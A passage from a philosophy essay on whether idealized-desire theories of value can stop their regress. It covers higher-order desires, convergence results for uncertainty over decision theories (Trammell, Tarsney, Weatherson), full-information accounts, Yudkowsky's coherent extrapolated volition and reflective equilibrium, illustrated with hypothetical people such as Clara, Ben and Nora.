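It is harder to say what Clara would have resisted, because the community changed what she finds objectionable. If she watched a recording of her own training today, she might well approve of it. Christman's condition on inhibited reflection is meant to discount that approval. To apply it, someone has to work out how Clara would react with her judgment restored, which means extrapolating her attitudes to decide which of them to extrapolate. Christman later replaced the resistance test with a test of whether a person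 would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on its history. That works for the woman whose father bullied her into practicing the piano, but it doesn't settle whose reflection counts.

Nothing in Ben's history disqualifies either of his desires, since he loves his father for ordinary reasons and nobody tricked him into playing the viola. He is therefore as torn between them as before.

### Lewis's definition of valuing

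Lewis needed an account of valuing because his definition of value in terms of ideal conditions left open what valuing is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he followed Frankfurt and took valuing something to be desiring to desire it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's description of the resulting theory as "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

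Lewis moved above the first order because of the example of a thoughtful addict who desires his high but does not value it, and who hates himself for desiring it. The addict values the ordinary state of mind that he wishes he desired. The example supports going up one level, but it does not by itself favor the second order over the third. On Lewis's definition, Stump's former Baptist values abstinence until his leftover wish to want it fades, although he would deny that he does. A defender can reply that such cases are rare and that a definition only has to fit how people generally use the word "value".

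The definition needs no backing from a higher desire because it does not claim that second-order desires have authority over the rest. Lewis's theory relies mostly on the ideal conditions instead. He thought they consist of "full imaginative acquaintance", which is roughly imagining as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like if the thing were realized. Clara now values giving away her savings, but whether it is a value for her depends on what she would want to want after fully imagining both that life and the one she left. Ruth's exhaustion may have removed her desire for other work but not her wish that she still wanted it. If so, she still values it. Ben wants to want both of his futures, so he values both.

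### Where an extrapolation could stop

The table compares what the proposals imply about Clara, Ben and Ruth.

| Proposal | What ends the regress | Clara, manipulated | Ben, torn | Ruth, tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholeheartedness | A decision, with no conflict found or expected | Accepts her desire | No stopping point yet | Rejects her way of stopping |
| Satisfaction | No tendency to change | Accepts her desire | No stopping point yet | Accepts her routine, unless she must have reflected |
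| Evaluative judgment | Nobody can reject all her values at once | Accepts her desire | Silent if he judges the options equal | Her judgment stands if it survives the tiredness |
| Policy | No other policy opposes it | Accepts her desire | He can settle it by adopting a policy | Old policies stand, even outdated ones |
| Motive to act for reasons | Questioning the motive uses it | Accepts her desire | Leaves him torn | Counts her drifting as weakened agency |
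| Preference that includes itself | The preference covers itself | Rejects it if training explains it | Silent until he prefers one ordering | She may have no such preference |
| Practical identity | The need for reasons as a human being | May reject it | Allows both identities | Asks for reflection she has not done |
| History | Absence of distorting influence | Rejects her desire | Allows both desires | Doubtful |
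| Desire to desire | A definition of valuing | Depends on ideal conditions | He values both | She may still value other work |

Satisfaction mostly describes how people do stop. So does Frankfurt's appeal to what a person cannot help caring about, unless he adds the change in his footnote. Sayre-McCord and Smith's account in *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* is openly descriptive. They propose that a belief or desire is a person's own if it is stable under new experience, information and reflection, whatever the reason for its stability. Their example is a mother who will keep believing that her son is a responsible supermarket employee no matter what she hears. Her belief is wishful thinking, but it is still characteristically hers. Someone extrapolating Clara's values could use such facts to predict which of her desires will be hard to change. But if he stopped wherever she had become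 immovable, he would be accepting desires her community had shaped just because it had shaped them thoroughly.

Frankfurt's comparison with arithmetic gives the extrapolator more guidance, because it ties stopping to what further reflection would produce. Clara can only guess what that is, but the extrapolator can ask what she would think after a month of proper sleep, or after long talks with people who left, and continue until the answers stop changing. He still has to choose which further checks count, and the idea of wholeheartedness doesn't determine which ones do.

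A person's policies can sometimes determine where an extrapolation should start. If Ruth has resolved never to decide about her career after a night shift, then an extrapolation of her views about nursing should start from Ruth after a holiday. People have few policies this explicit, and Clara's may tell her to ignore anyone who has left the community. The historical theories give a reason to discount a rule that her teachers installed to keep her from reconsidering, but they cannot determine which of her remaining attitudes should have final authority.

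Velleman and Korsgaard show, at most, that some questions need no answer, so the extrapolator can consult Ben's reasons without first proving to him that reasons matter. But Ben still wants two incompatible lives, even though he is rested and well informed and nobody has manipulated him. He could end the conflict by adopting a policy. If the extrapolator adopted one for him, the extrapolator would be making Ben's choice rather than finding out what it was.

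## Higher levels of uncertainty that converge

The proposals so far are all attempts to find a point where the questions stop. The questions could also go on forever while the answers converge, as the sequence 0.3, 0.33, 0.333, ... converges to one third. Philosophers have worked out this idea for uncertainty rather than for desire.

A woman choosing between a safe job and a risky one may not know how the risky job would turn out. Decision theories are rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. The standard one tells her to compare the average value of each job's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person may instead give extra weight to the bad outcomes. If the woman does not know which theory is right, she faces the same regress Nora faced when she was unsure whether she ought to get even. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*,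 counts these higher-level doubts among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

### A case where the answers meet

Suppose an act will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The woman considering it gives equal credence, or degree of belief, to two rules for valuing it. Under the first, the act's value is the average, 5. Under the second, which is more cautious, its value is the midpoint between the minimum and the average, 2.5.

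She now thinks the right score is either 5 or 2.5, with equal probability. This is the same sort of problem she started with, so she can apply both rules again. The average of 5 and 2.5 is 3.75, and the midpoint between 2.5 and 3.75 is 3.125. She can repeat this as often as she likes.

| Round | Average rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.125 | 0.625 |
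| 3 | 3.438 | 3.281 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 3.359 | 3.320 | 0.039 |

If *h* is the higher score in one round and *l* the lower, the next two scores are (*h* + *l*)/2 and (*h* + 3*l*)/4. They differ by (*h* − *l*)/4, so each round cuts the gap to a quarter of its size. The quantity (*h* + 2*l*)/3 stays the same from round to round. Since it starts at 10/3, both scores converge to 10/3, or about 3.33.

The woman is as unsure about the two rules as she was at the start, but she has a definite score for the act. If her alternative is worth exactly 3, both rules favor the act from the second round on. If the alternative is worth 3.3, they first agree in the fourth round. If it is worth exactly 10/3, they never agree, because the average rule always scores the act slightly above the alternative and the cautious rule always scores it slightly below. She can still use the algebra above to show that the two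 options tie.

### Trammell's conditions

The example adapts one by Philip Trammell, who in 2021 proved that scores converge under much more general conditions. In his framework, a person chooses from a finite set of acts and considers a finite number of states of the world possible. Each act has some degree of "choiceworthiness" in each state. An act's "subjective choiceworthiness" is how worthy of choice it is for someone in her position, given everything she is unsure about.

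Trammell assumes that subjective choiceworthiness is cardinal, so the order of the options and the sizes of the differences between them are both meaningful. In his example, he has a back injury and could see a good doctor, a very slightly worse doctor or no doctor. He thinks the difference between the two doctors is plainly smaller than the difference between the worse doctor and none. He also assumes that real numbers can represent all such differences, which excludes views on which one kind of value is infinitely more important than another.

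A first-level rule turns an act's scores in each state into a single score. A second-level rule does the same with the first-level rules' scores, and so on. Trammell defines the score at any level as the subjective choiceworthiness the act would have for someone who knew the correct rule at that level. This puts all the scores on one scale.

His first theorem has these conditions:

- The person gives positive credence to only finitely many decision theories.
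- Each of these theories is complete, meaning that it scores the acts whatever the scores and probabilities it has to work from.
- Each is continuous, meaning that slight changes in the scores it works from make only slight changes in the scores it gives.
- She accepts the Dominance Principle. If every score she takes seriously for an act at some level is at least *x*, and one is higher, then the act is worth more than *x*. If every score is at most *x*, and one is lower, then it is worth less than *x*.
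- She accepts the Analog Principle, that the correct rule is the same at every level.

If all of these hold, every act in any finite set has exactly one subjective choiceworthiness for her.

The Dominance Principle requires that whenever the scores at one level differ, the scores at the next fall strictly between the lowest and the highest, so the range keeps shrinking. But it could shrink by smaller and smaller steps without ever approaching zero. For example, the lowest score could start at 0 and rise by 1, then by 1/2, then by 1/4, never passing 2, while the highest fell from 10 toward 8 in the same way. Continuity and the Analog Principle together rule this out.

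Trammell's second theorem does without both of them by adding more levels. If a range from 2 to 8 is left after all the finite levels, someone can still propose a rule for dealing with it, such as taking the midpoint, and someone else can doubt that rule. Trammell numbers these further levels with the transfinite ordinals, which mathematicians use to continue counting after all the whole numbers. At each level, finite or transfinite, the person must give credence to only finitely many rules, all of them complete, and she must accept the Dominance Principle. The range then has to close, because any remaining gap would shrink again at a later level.

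In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), Christian Tarsney calls this the most promising argument for convergence, but he does not think it solves the problem in general. The well-known rule of acting on the most probable moral theory adopts that theory's score even when every other theory's is lower, which the Dominance Principle forbids. Another rule, choosing the act most likely to be permissible, does not seem to produce cardinal scores. Tarsney also thinks an ideal reasoner should give some credence to infinitely many rules, with no limit on how high or low their scores can go, which can also prevent convergence.

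### Rules that refuse to compromise

Now suppose the woman's two rules are "take the minimum" and "take the maximum". They score the act at 0 and 10. In the next round she applies the rules to those scores and gets 0 and 10 again. The gap never shrinks, and adding transfinite levels makes no difference if she has the same two rules there.

Trammell calls such rules "stubborn", and even a little credence in one can cause trouble. Suppose the woman gives 99 percent credence to the average rule and 1 percent to the minimum rule. The first scores are 5 and 0. In the second round the average rule gives 4.95, because it allows for the small chance that 0 is right, and the minimum rule still gives 0. The average rule's score falls by 1 percent each round, halving about every 69 rounds. In the limit the act is worth 0, and she should prefer a certain 0.001 to an even chance of 10. Trammell finds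 results like this deeply counterintuitive but admits that he cannot fully rule out stubborn theories. He points out that the range can still close if she keeps reaching levels at which she takes only compromising rules seriously, even if stubborn rules are common at the levels in between. But a person who gives the minimum rule any credence will probably give it some at every level.

Convergence also depends on keeping the scale fixed. William MacAskill described a choice between two acts in which the second is better by 1 with probability 18/23, and the first is better by 4 with probability 5/23. The chooser has credence 18/23 in the average rule and 5/23 in a rule that averages the square roots of each act's lead over the worst option. After one round, the average rule puts the first act ahead by 2/23, and the square-root rule puts the second ahead by 8/23. If she may rescale these leads,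 she can multiply them by 23/2, which makes the first act better by 1 with probability 18/23 and the second better by 4 with probability 5/23. The acts have traded places, and they will do so again in every later round.

Trammell replies that we can't rescale one level separately from the others, because the scores at all levels are claims about the same quantity. He also considers the square-root rule incoherent as stated, because its results depend on the choice of units. His reply is good as long as all the scores really are about one quantity.

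### Eliminating options, stopping early or never starting

Andrew Sepielli hoped for a simpler way out. He suspected that each step upward would permanently eliminate at least one option. This sometimes happens. If the woman could have a guaranteed 4 instead of the act worth 0 or 10, her original two rules disagree in the first round but both reject the act in the second. The tie at 10/3 is a counterexample to the general claim, since neither option is eliminated in any round.

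In his essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli suggests that people need rules only for the doubts they are conscious of. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord without wondering about it. In practice, then, the regress ends wherever conscious doubt does. This doesn't satisfy Sepielli, because losing a doubt does not make an action less risky. Suppose a doctor is unsure about giving a child some medicine, but her doubts vanish after a large swig of coffee and she prescribes it. She is as reckless as a doctor who prescribes it while still in doubt. Frankfurt had much the same trouble with his "saving fatigue". Sepielli concludes that going up a level only postpones recklessness, but he thinks the delay is worth something, because someone who combines the rules she finds plausible gives each of them some weight instead of picking one and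 ignoring others she thinks may be right.

Tarsney stops the regress at the second level. He imagines a reasoner with unlimited powers of calculation but no special insight into morality. If no rule applied to her until she had dealt with her doubts about it, and she had doubts at every level, then no choice would ever be rational for her. Tarsney finds this unacceptable, so he concludes that at least one rule applies to people whether or not they believe it. His candidate is the enkratic principle, that people should respond appropriately to their beliefs about their reasons for acting. In the version he uses for illustration, they should maximize expected choiceworthiness. Nora should then get even, which had the lower expected badness, even if she doubts the principle itself.

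Counting Nora's doubts about what matters while ignoring her doubts about how to handle them may look arbitrary. Tarsney answers that a belief about what rationality requires is not itself a belief about what speaks for or against an act. He adds that it would be odd if no requirement of rationality could bind people who think it probably doesn't apply to them, because a person who was 47 percent confident that she was required to do something could then infer with certainty that she was not. These are good reasons to think that some rule holds regardless of what people believe, but they are less help in finding out which rule it is, and Tarsney himself leans toward a different version of the principle.

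In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Brian Weatherson rejects the first step toward these higher levels. He argues that uncertainty about facts should change what people do, but uncertainty about right and wrong should not. If Carla is baking a cake and is nearly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener rather than arsenic, she should still leave it out. But if Martha is nearly sure that eating meat is permissible, and she is right, then on Weatherson's view she does nothing wrong by ordering steak. If she refused it just to be safe, she would be acting out of concern for doing right, whatever that turns out to be, rather than for the cow. Weatherson follows Michael Smith in regarding this motive as a kind of fetish.

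Weatherson also uses the regress against his opponents. A woman has to choose among options that various moral theories rate differently:

| Option | Chance that it is permissible | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | −8 |
| C | 50% | −7 |
| D | 40% | −1 |

Ted Lockhart would have her choose the option most likely to be permissible, so he favors B and ranks D last. Sepielli would have her maximize expected moral value, so he favors D and ranks B last. She decides to avoid both last-ranked options and picks C, which neither recommends. Option A, which she considers horrible, is in fact the right thing to do. Weatherson argues that every theory, including Lockhart's and Sepielli's, judges some people by a standard they sincerely reject. He thinks the standard might as well be what is really valuable.

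Abelard Podgorski gives a case that makes Weatherson's view hard to accept, and Tarsney finds it nearly decisive. A woman thinks two moral theories equally likely. She can take a safe option worth 0 or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes. The first theory values the first outcome at 1 and the second at −2, and the second theory reverses these values. On either theory the risky option is worth −0.5 on average, so both recommend the safe option. But suppose she knows that the first outcome will occur if the first theory is true, and the second outcome if the second theory is true. Then the risky option is certain to be worth 1. Weatherson's view still tells her to take the safe option, though she knows it is worse. Pamela Robinson has defended the contrary view of the case. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues more generally that the difference between moral and factual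 uncertainty is only apparent.

Weatherson's position seems harsh partly because it is easy to hear as a claim about blame. In a review of Weatherson's later book, *Normative Externalism*, Russell (2020) objects that people who do the best they can with their evidence are blameless even when they act wrongly. That could be true even if their uncertainty did not change what they ought to have done.

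### A learner with no final level

The alignment researcher Abram Demski has proposed building an AI system that is uncertain at every level. *Normativity* (abramdemski, 2020) observes that what someone should do depends on her goals, her beliefs and how to combine them, and that people can reasonably doubt any method of combining them. Demski therefore wants a system to learn about all the levels and treat none as the foundation. People could tell it that an action was bad, that it had misread their feedback, or that its way of interpreting feedback in general was flawed. The reason, given in the earlier post *Learning Normativity*, is that no type of feedback is perfectly trustworthy and nobody can perfectly define the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, at any level.

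Demski wants a level that oversees every level, including itself, so that it is not just one more level with doubts of its own. He compares it to the first infinite cardinal, ℵ₀, which does not get larger when one adds 1 to it, unlike the first infinite ordinal, ω, whose successor ω + 1 is larger. The comparison describes what he is looking for but does not show that anyone can build it. One commenter asked what would constrain a system that could revise anything about itself. Demski answered that it would still have a rigid core, as a programmable computer has fixed hardware, but that the core would assume very little. People would still have to choose that core, which brings back the designers' regress that Robinson describes.

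There is also the practical difficulty, as *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out, that people can give explicit feedback at only so many levels. If the system did not apply what it learned at one level to the others, it would remain very uncertain at the higher levels, which would make learning at the lower ones almost impossible.

### From uncertainty to desires

Nora's higher-order wishes form a series much like the woman's rules, but they may not converge as the rules do, because the woman's credences concern a question that has an answer. Two contradictory decision theories cannot both be right, and she gives weight to each because it might be the true one. Neither of Ben's desires, however, is a mistake, and the weight he gives to one is not the probability that it is correct. A compromise between two theories can protect someone from being badly wrong, but if Ben took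 a job halfway between his father and the orchestra, he might have neither of the things he wants.

Beliefs about value can even change while the valuing stays the same. In an example Weatherson adapts from Buchak, Annie gets weak evidence that her brother has done something terrible. She would not value their relationship if he had done it. Her credence that he did it rises slightly, but she values the relationship exactly as much as before.

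Desires also lack the common scale that Trammell's theorems need. Nora's desire for revenge is about her colleague, and her wish not to want revenge is about herself. There is no obvious way to determine how much of one equals a given amount of the other. If the extrapolator picks his own units at each level, he may face the same problem as in MacAskill's example, where the result flips every time he goes up a level.

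The levels also differ. Someone who has never thought about eighth-order rules is uncertain about them, which is all Trammell requires. But people tend to have no preferences beyond the first few levels. The Analog Principle suggests a partial remedy, since a person might apply one settled way of treating conflicts among her wishes at every level. Suppose Nora's wishes differed only over how much of her anger to keep, and she always wanted a compromise between them. Then going up the levels could narrow the disagreement much as it did for the woman with two rules. But many wishes about values are hard to compromise on. A believer may want to keep her faith whatever arguments she meets, and also want to follow good arguments wherever they lead. These two wishes can stay as far apart as the minimum and the maximum.

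Tarsney's stopping point does not carry over easily either, because he needs a rule that binds people whether or not they accept it. An idealizing subjectivist who said the same about a rule for ranking Nora's desires would be giving authority to something other than Nora's attitudes. Weatherson is even further from subjectivism. In *Normative Externalism*, as quoted in Field's (2020) review, he says people should follow their good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own". Idealizing subjectivists hold nearly the opposite about what is good for a person.

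The convergence results could still help someone predict what Nora would want. There may well be a fact about what she would want after a month with her forgiving aunt, and another about what she would want after a month with the therapist. The extrapolator can be uncertain about both facts, and about how to handle that uncertainty, in the way Trammell describes. But he can assign probabilities to "the aunt is the right choice" and "the therapist is the right choice" only if something makes one of them right.

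## The choice of an idealization procedure

Suppose a month with her aunt would be a better guide to Nora's values than a month with the therapist. Something has to make that true. It might be a standard that applies to Nora whatever she thinks of it, such as the rule that better-informed reflection counts for more. It might also be her present opinion about how to reflect, if she trusts her aunt, or the opinion she would hold after reflecting, when she could judge both advisers more wisely.

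### Full information

Most philosophers who define a person's good by her idealized desires have started with full knowledge, a standard that is hard to object to. According to the full-information theories that Norlin (1995) reviews, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the lives open to her.

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and the desires that survive count as rational. A man who hoards money because he grew up poor might think of his healthy bank balance every time he felt the urge to hoard, until the urge faded. Brandt allowed no praise, rewards or moral language, because he wanted the facts alone to change the person's desires.

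In 1986, Peter Railton instead treated the idealized self as an adviser, asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 explains why. A woman who wants to see a film ought to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no wish to look. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a sick and homesick traveler who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

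Michael Smith used a similar test in 1994 for reasons rather than for well-being. On his view, a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of them would want them to do, and he hoped that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. Full rationality includes having coherent desires as well as informed ones, so Smith's procedure can continue after Brandt's has finished. If Ben vividly pictured both his father's old age and life in the orchestra, and still wanted both, Brandt would ask nothing more of him. Smith would have him look for more general desires that could justify some of the others. The facts about Ben's father and the orchestra don't settle whether Ben has to take this extra step.

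### Too many lives for one judge

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. He argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of first kisses. A fully informed adviser would have to know what each of a woman's possible first kisses would be like for her, but after several, the adviser could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anybody. Whole lives raise the same difficulty. To know what it would be like to stay with his father and never wonder about the orchestra, Ben would have to lack the memories he needs to compare that life with others.

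The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. crazy88's post sets out Sobel's doubts about this. Someone who remembers a thousand lives sees things so differently from the people who lived them that she may misjudge what she remembers. She may also go mad, or decide that her actual self would be better off dead, much as a person might despair of life after a brain injury because she compares it with life before. Even without amnesia there would be too many advisers, because a fully informed Ben of thirty and a fully informed Ben of sixty could give different advice.

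Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion by thinking about personality. The traits that let someone see the appeal of a quiet religious life may prevent her from seeing the appeal of a political career. A being who could appreciate every life equally would hardly be a particular person, and it is unclear why any of us should defer to it.

Such an adviser could also be very strange. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves have an 80 percent chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for no reason that anyone alive today could understand. He wouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but he would stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He gives more weight to a warning from incomprehensible advisers than to a positive instruction. This rule about how far to rely on the advisers is prudent, but it leaves open whether they are right about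 what present people value.

These objections are strongest against a single mind that surveys everything. crazy88's post therefore considers a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The extrapolator simulates many versions of Ben, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and appoints some of them to vote and trade with each other. None of them needs amnesia, but none has lived all the lives, so each may overrate or underrate his own. Somebody also has to choose the members. If most of Ben's possible lives would drive him mad, a random selection would produce a mad parliament. The choice of members and voting rules needs a justification that complete information about every version of Ben would not supply.

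### Why idealize at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should want to improve them before consulting them. A man who wants to know the time has good reason to check the battery in his watch, because there is a correct time and a weak battery could make the watch show the wrong one. If the time were whatever his watch showed, a new battery could not make the watch more accurate, so he would not have this reason to check the battery.

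Idealizing subjectivists seem to be like the man whose watch determines the time, since they deny that reflection has to match some independent fact about Nora's good. They could consult her actual desires, but these would often give absurd results. Improved desires give more plausible results, but Enoch suspects idealizing subjectivists of choosing the improvements to get those results. He objects less to philosophers who openly revise the ordinary idea of value rather than describe it. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

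Sobel's main reply is that idealizing tracks what the options are like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. They can run the test double-blind so that nobody steers it toward a favorite. They need only believe that each flavor tastes a certain way to her and that leftover toothpaste would disguise it, not that one flavor is her favorite independently of her reactions. Likewise, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart because she doesn't know how badly they would get on. In Sobel's view, she desires the marriage as she imagines it, and in that sense not really the marriage she would get.

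This is a good answer about information, although Enoch still resisted it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. It does less to justify the rest of the procedure. The testers can make the woman equally hungry when she tastes each flavor, but they also have to decide how hungry. If she prefers chocolate when hungry and lemon when full, she can know both facts and still have no single favorite. Similarly, the therapist would regard Nora's anger as part of seeing clearly what her colleague did, while the aunt would regard it as a distortion, like toothpaste before a tasting, even if both knew every fact. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders alike have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be. Correcting Nora's picture of her options is a different role from deciding which of her moods to trust.

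Sobel's reply is also in some tension with his earlier work. The reply depends on giving people a perfect forecast of their options, but his argument about first kisses suggests that nobody could have one. He accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee such a forecast.

Colors suggest another answer to Enoch. Perhaps being red is just looking red to normal people in daylight. A coat can then look red under a shop's lamps without being red, so it makes sense to check it by the window before buying it. A property can therefore depend on people's responses and still require the right conditions. But people already agree that daylight is the right condition for judging color, while they have no comparable agreement about whether a woman sees an insult better when she is angry or when she is calm.

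### What the person trusts now

Nora may have her own view about which conditions to use, and a subjectivist could let her choose them. If she trusts her aunt, a cool head and a good night's sleep, those conditions count for her, and nobody has to show that they are better in general.

This approach could also answer Rosati's complaint that the judgments of a fully informed self lack authority over the actual person. The theory identifies a person with her current motivations, so it cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivations. Nora's wish to be forgiving could then help determine which version of Nora should advise her.

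But Nora would also like to be someone who minds when people take advantage of her, and that ideal favors the therapist. She can't settle this by reflecting in whatever way she thinks best, because she hasn't decided which way is best. A divided committee has the same problem if it tries to vote on its voting rule before it has one.

Few people have an explicit plan for working out their values. Nora may have an implicit one that the extrapolator only has to carry out, but if she were forced to pick a procedure, she might choose her aunt after a good lunch and the therapist after a bad meeting. If the extrapolator treats one choice as her plan and the other as a mistake, he is already interpreting her, and he needs a reason for that interpretation. He also needs a separate argument for letting her opinions about how to reflect take priority over everything else she wants.

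Clara's case is worse for this view, even though she isn't torn. Suppose she believes that the way to find out what she values is to talk with the community's leaders and avoid everyone who has left. If her present opinion determines the procedure, then whatever comes out of those talks is by definition what she values, and she can't have picked the wrong procedure. Idealizing subjectivists wanted to allow for mistakes about one's own values, but this version makes people infallible about how to find them.

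People don't usually treat their own methods this way. Ben might decide to score his two futures on ten considerations and go with the higher total. If the total favored leaving his father in a nursing home, he might well conclude that the scoring was flawed.

A theorist could require Clara to learn the facts about her community whether she wants to or not. That would probably do her good, but it would also override the wishes of people whose reluctance is more understandable, such as a man who does not want to know whether he carries the gene for his mother's fatal illness. The requirement would not come from Clara's attitudes, so the theorist would have to defend it as a standard that holds regardless of them.

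### What a wiser self would trust

The claim that Clara wouldn't trust the leaders if she were thinking clearly appeals to her idealized opinion, and it is circular unless someone can say which idealization produces clear thinking. After a month among former members, she would probably recommend that others do the same, but after another month with the leaders, she would recommend the leaders. A procedure can easily produce people who approve of it, so their approval rules out very few procedures.

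We could loosen the circle by starting from the person as she is and allowing only small changes, each of which she approves in advance. A rested Clara is a better judge of what to do next than an exhausted one, and she could choose the following step. But her leaders may have worked in small steps too. She could have agreed to shorter nights, then to fewer calls home, and by the time they asked for her savings, she had changed enough to agree to that as well. Even if she approved every step, the last one might have appalled her when she first joined.

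A careful designer would therefore add checks. For example, ten copies of Nora could think about her grudge for a thousand years, taking each step in their reasoning only after ten more copies had spent a thousand years on that step and approved it. But it is hard to justify using ten copies rather than a hundred, or leaving the checkers unchecked. For any procedure the designer chooses, someone can describe a larger one that might catch a mistake it missed.

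In real life, people stop checking because it takes time and money. An engineer tests a bridge until further tests are no longer worth the delay. That reason doesn't apply here, because imaginary copies take no time or money and the procedure has to define what Nora values, not estimate it. If the definition specifies ten copies, the answer from a hundred copies is wrong wherever it differs from theirs, even if it looks much wiser.

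The designer could instead define Nora's values as whatever the answers approach as the procedure grows, much as Trammell's scores approach a limit. But a procedure can grow in more than one way. Suppose *n* copies of Nora reflect for *t* years and end up giving forgiveness a weight of *n*/(*n* + *t*), because company makes her more forgiving and time makes her less so. After a thousand years, ten copies would give forgiveness a weight of about 1 percent, a hundred copies about 9 percent, and a thousand copies 50 percent. Adding copies while the number of years stays fixed brings the weight toward 100 percent, and adding years while the number of copies stays fixed brings it toward zero. The limit therefore depends on which number the designer increases first, and that is another choice of procedure.

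In a real case, the answers might vary less. If every sensible way of enlarging the procedure led Nora to forgive, the designer would not have to choose among them, and small differences might be tolerable. But the definition can't guarantee this, because it depends on Nora's psychology.

### The self-reference in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 description of coherent extrapolated volition ends with two clauses about the proposal itself. The system should use people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted." The first clause lets Fred exclude a desire from his volition, and Yudkowsky uses the second to let the whole method rewrite or replace itself.

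If the clauses refer to what people wish now, the proposal inherits Nora's indecision and Clara's trust in her leaders. If they refer to what people would wish after extrapolation, the system has to extrapolate people to find out how to extrapolate them, and the programmers have to break this circle by supplying a first version.

Yudkowsky had planned for the system's influence to depend on how far people's extrapolated wishes agreed, but then worried about how this would affect changes to the method. He noted that if people have to compromise on every change to the rules, they will find it almost impossible to abolish the rule of compromise. He concluded that a first version should not begin with steps that are hard to reverse. Probably no first version could avoid such steps entirely, since it needs some way of combining people's wishes to work out what should replace it.

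The proposal is also circular over time. The system predicts what people would later regret and acts now to prevent it, but its actions help determine what those people become, and therefore what they regret. In 2004 Yudkowsky was still looking for an order of evaluation that would avoid "an infinite recursion".

The Arbital entry lists recursion among the reasons not to give this goal to the first advanced AI system. It also concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems value-laden. Calling greater self-control an improvement requires a judgment about which parts of a person should control the others.

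Part of the entry's case for the proposal is that people can agree on a method before they agree on results. Two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million can still agree to settle the question by experiment. Enoch's question applies to this comparison. The scientists can call one experiment better than another because the electron has a mass whatever they do. If extrapolation creates the answer instead of measuring it, people who disagree about how to extrapolate have no such fact to settle their dispute.

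crazy88's post avoids some of this by treating the proposal as a way for an AI system to learn roughly what people value, not as a definition of value. On that reading, ten copies are enough if they give a good enough estimate. But an estimate has to be an estimate of something, so anyone who takes this way out still needs a separate account of what makes it true that Nora values one thing rather than another.

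Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single grand theory of what matters for everyone to find. He expected people to reach the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". The people in the extrapolation would have to do the same. If they only asked what their own extrapolated selves would want, they would never reach an answer.

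## Reflective equilibrium and values that endorse themselves

If we justify each view by appealing to another, the regress can stop with views that need no justification or with views that justify one another. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known version of the second approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

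Nelson Goodman described the idea as it applies to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People defend a rule of inference by pointing to the inferences it allows, and defend an inference by pointing to the rule. They change a rule if it allows an inference that nobody can accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

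John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave it its name. Suppose Maya believes that people should always keep their promises. She also believes she was right to miss a lunch she had promised to attend, because she was driving an injured stranger to the hospital. She can add an exception to her principle or decide that she should have gone to the lunch. She keeps making revisions like these until her principles and her judgments about cases agree and she finds nothing more to change.

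Rawls began the process with only "considered judgments", which a person makes without hesitation when she is reasonably well informed, is not upset or frightened, and has nothing to gain from the answer. David Lewis was more permissive. He regarded both intuitions and theories as opinions, and thought that a person has not reached equilibrium if her theory conflicts with what she "cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room".

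### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow equilibrium, Maya finds principles that fit the judgments she started with and corrects only small irregularities. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares these principles to a grammar, which describes what speakers of a language already find acceptable. Clara wants to give her savings to the community that trained her, and a set of principles could describe her moral outlook accurately without giving her a reason to keep it.

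To reach a wide equilibrium, Maya also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and what psychology, economics and her other beliefs imply about them. Any of her judgments may change in the process. Rawls preferred wide equilibrium but doubted that anyone could fully reach it. Norman Daniels developed the idea further from the late 1970s. According to *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Rawls distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium partly in psychological terms, which Daniels deliberately avoided using.

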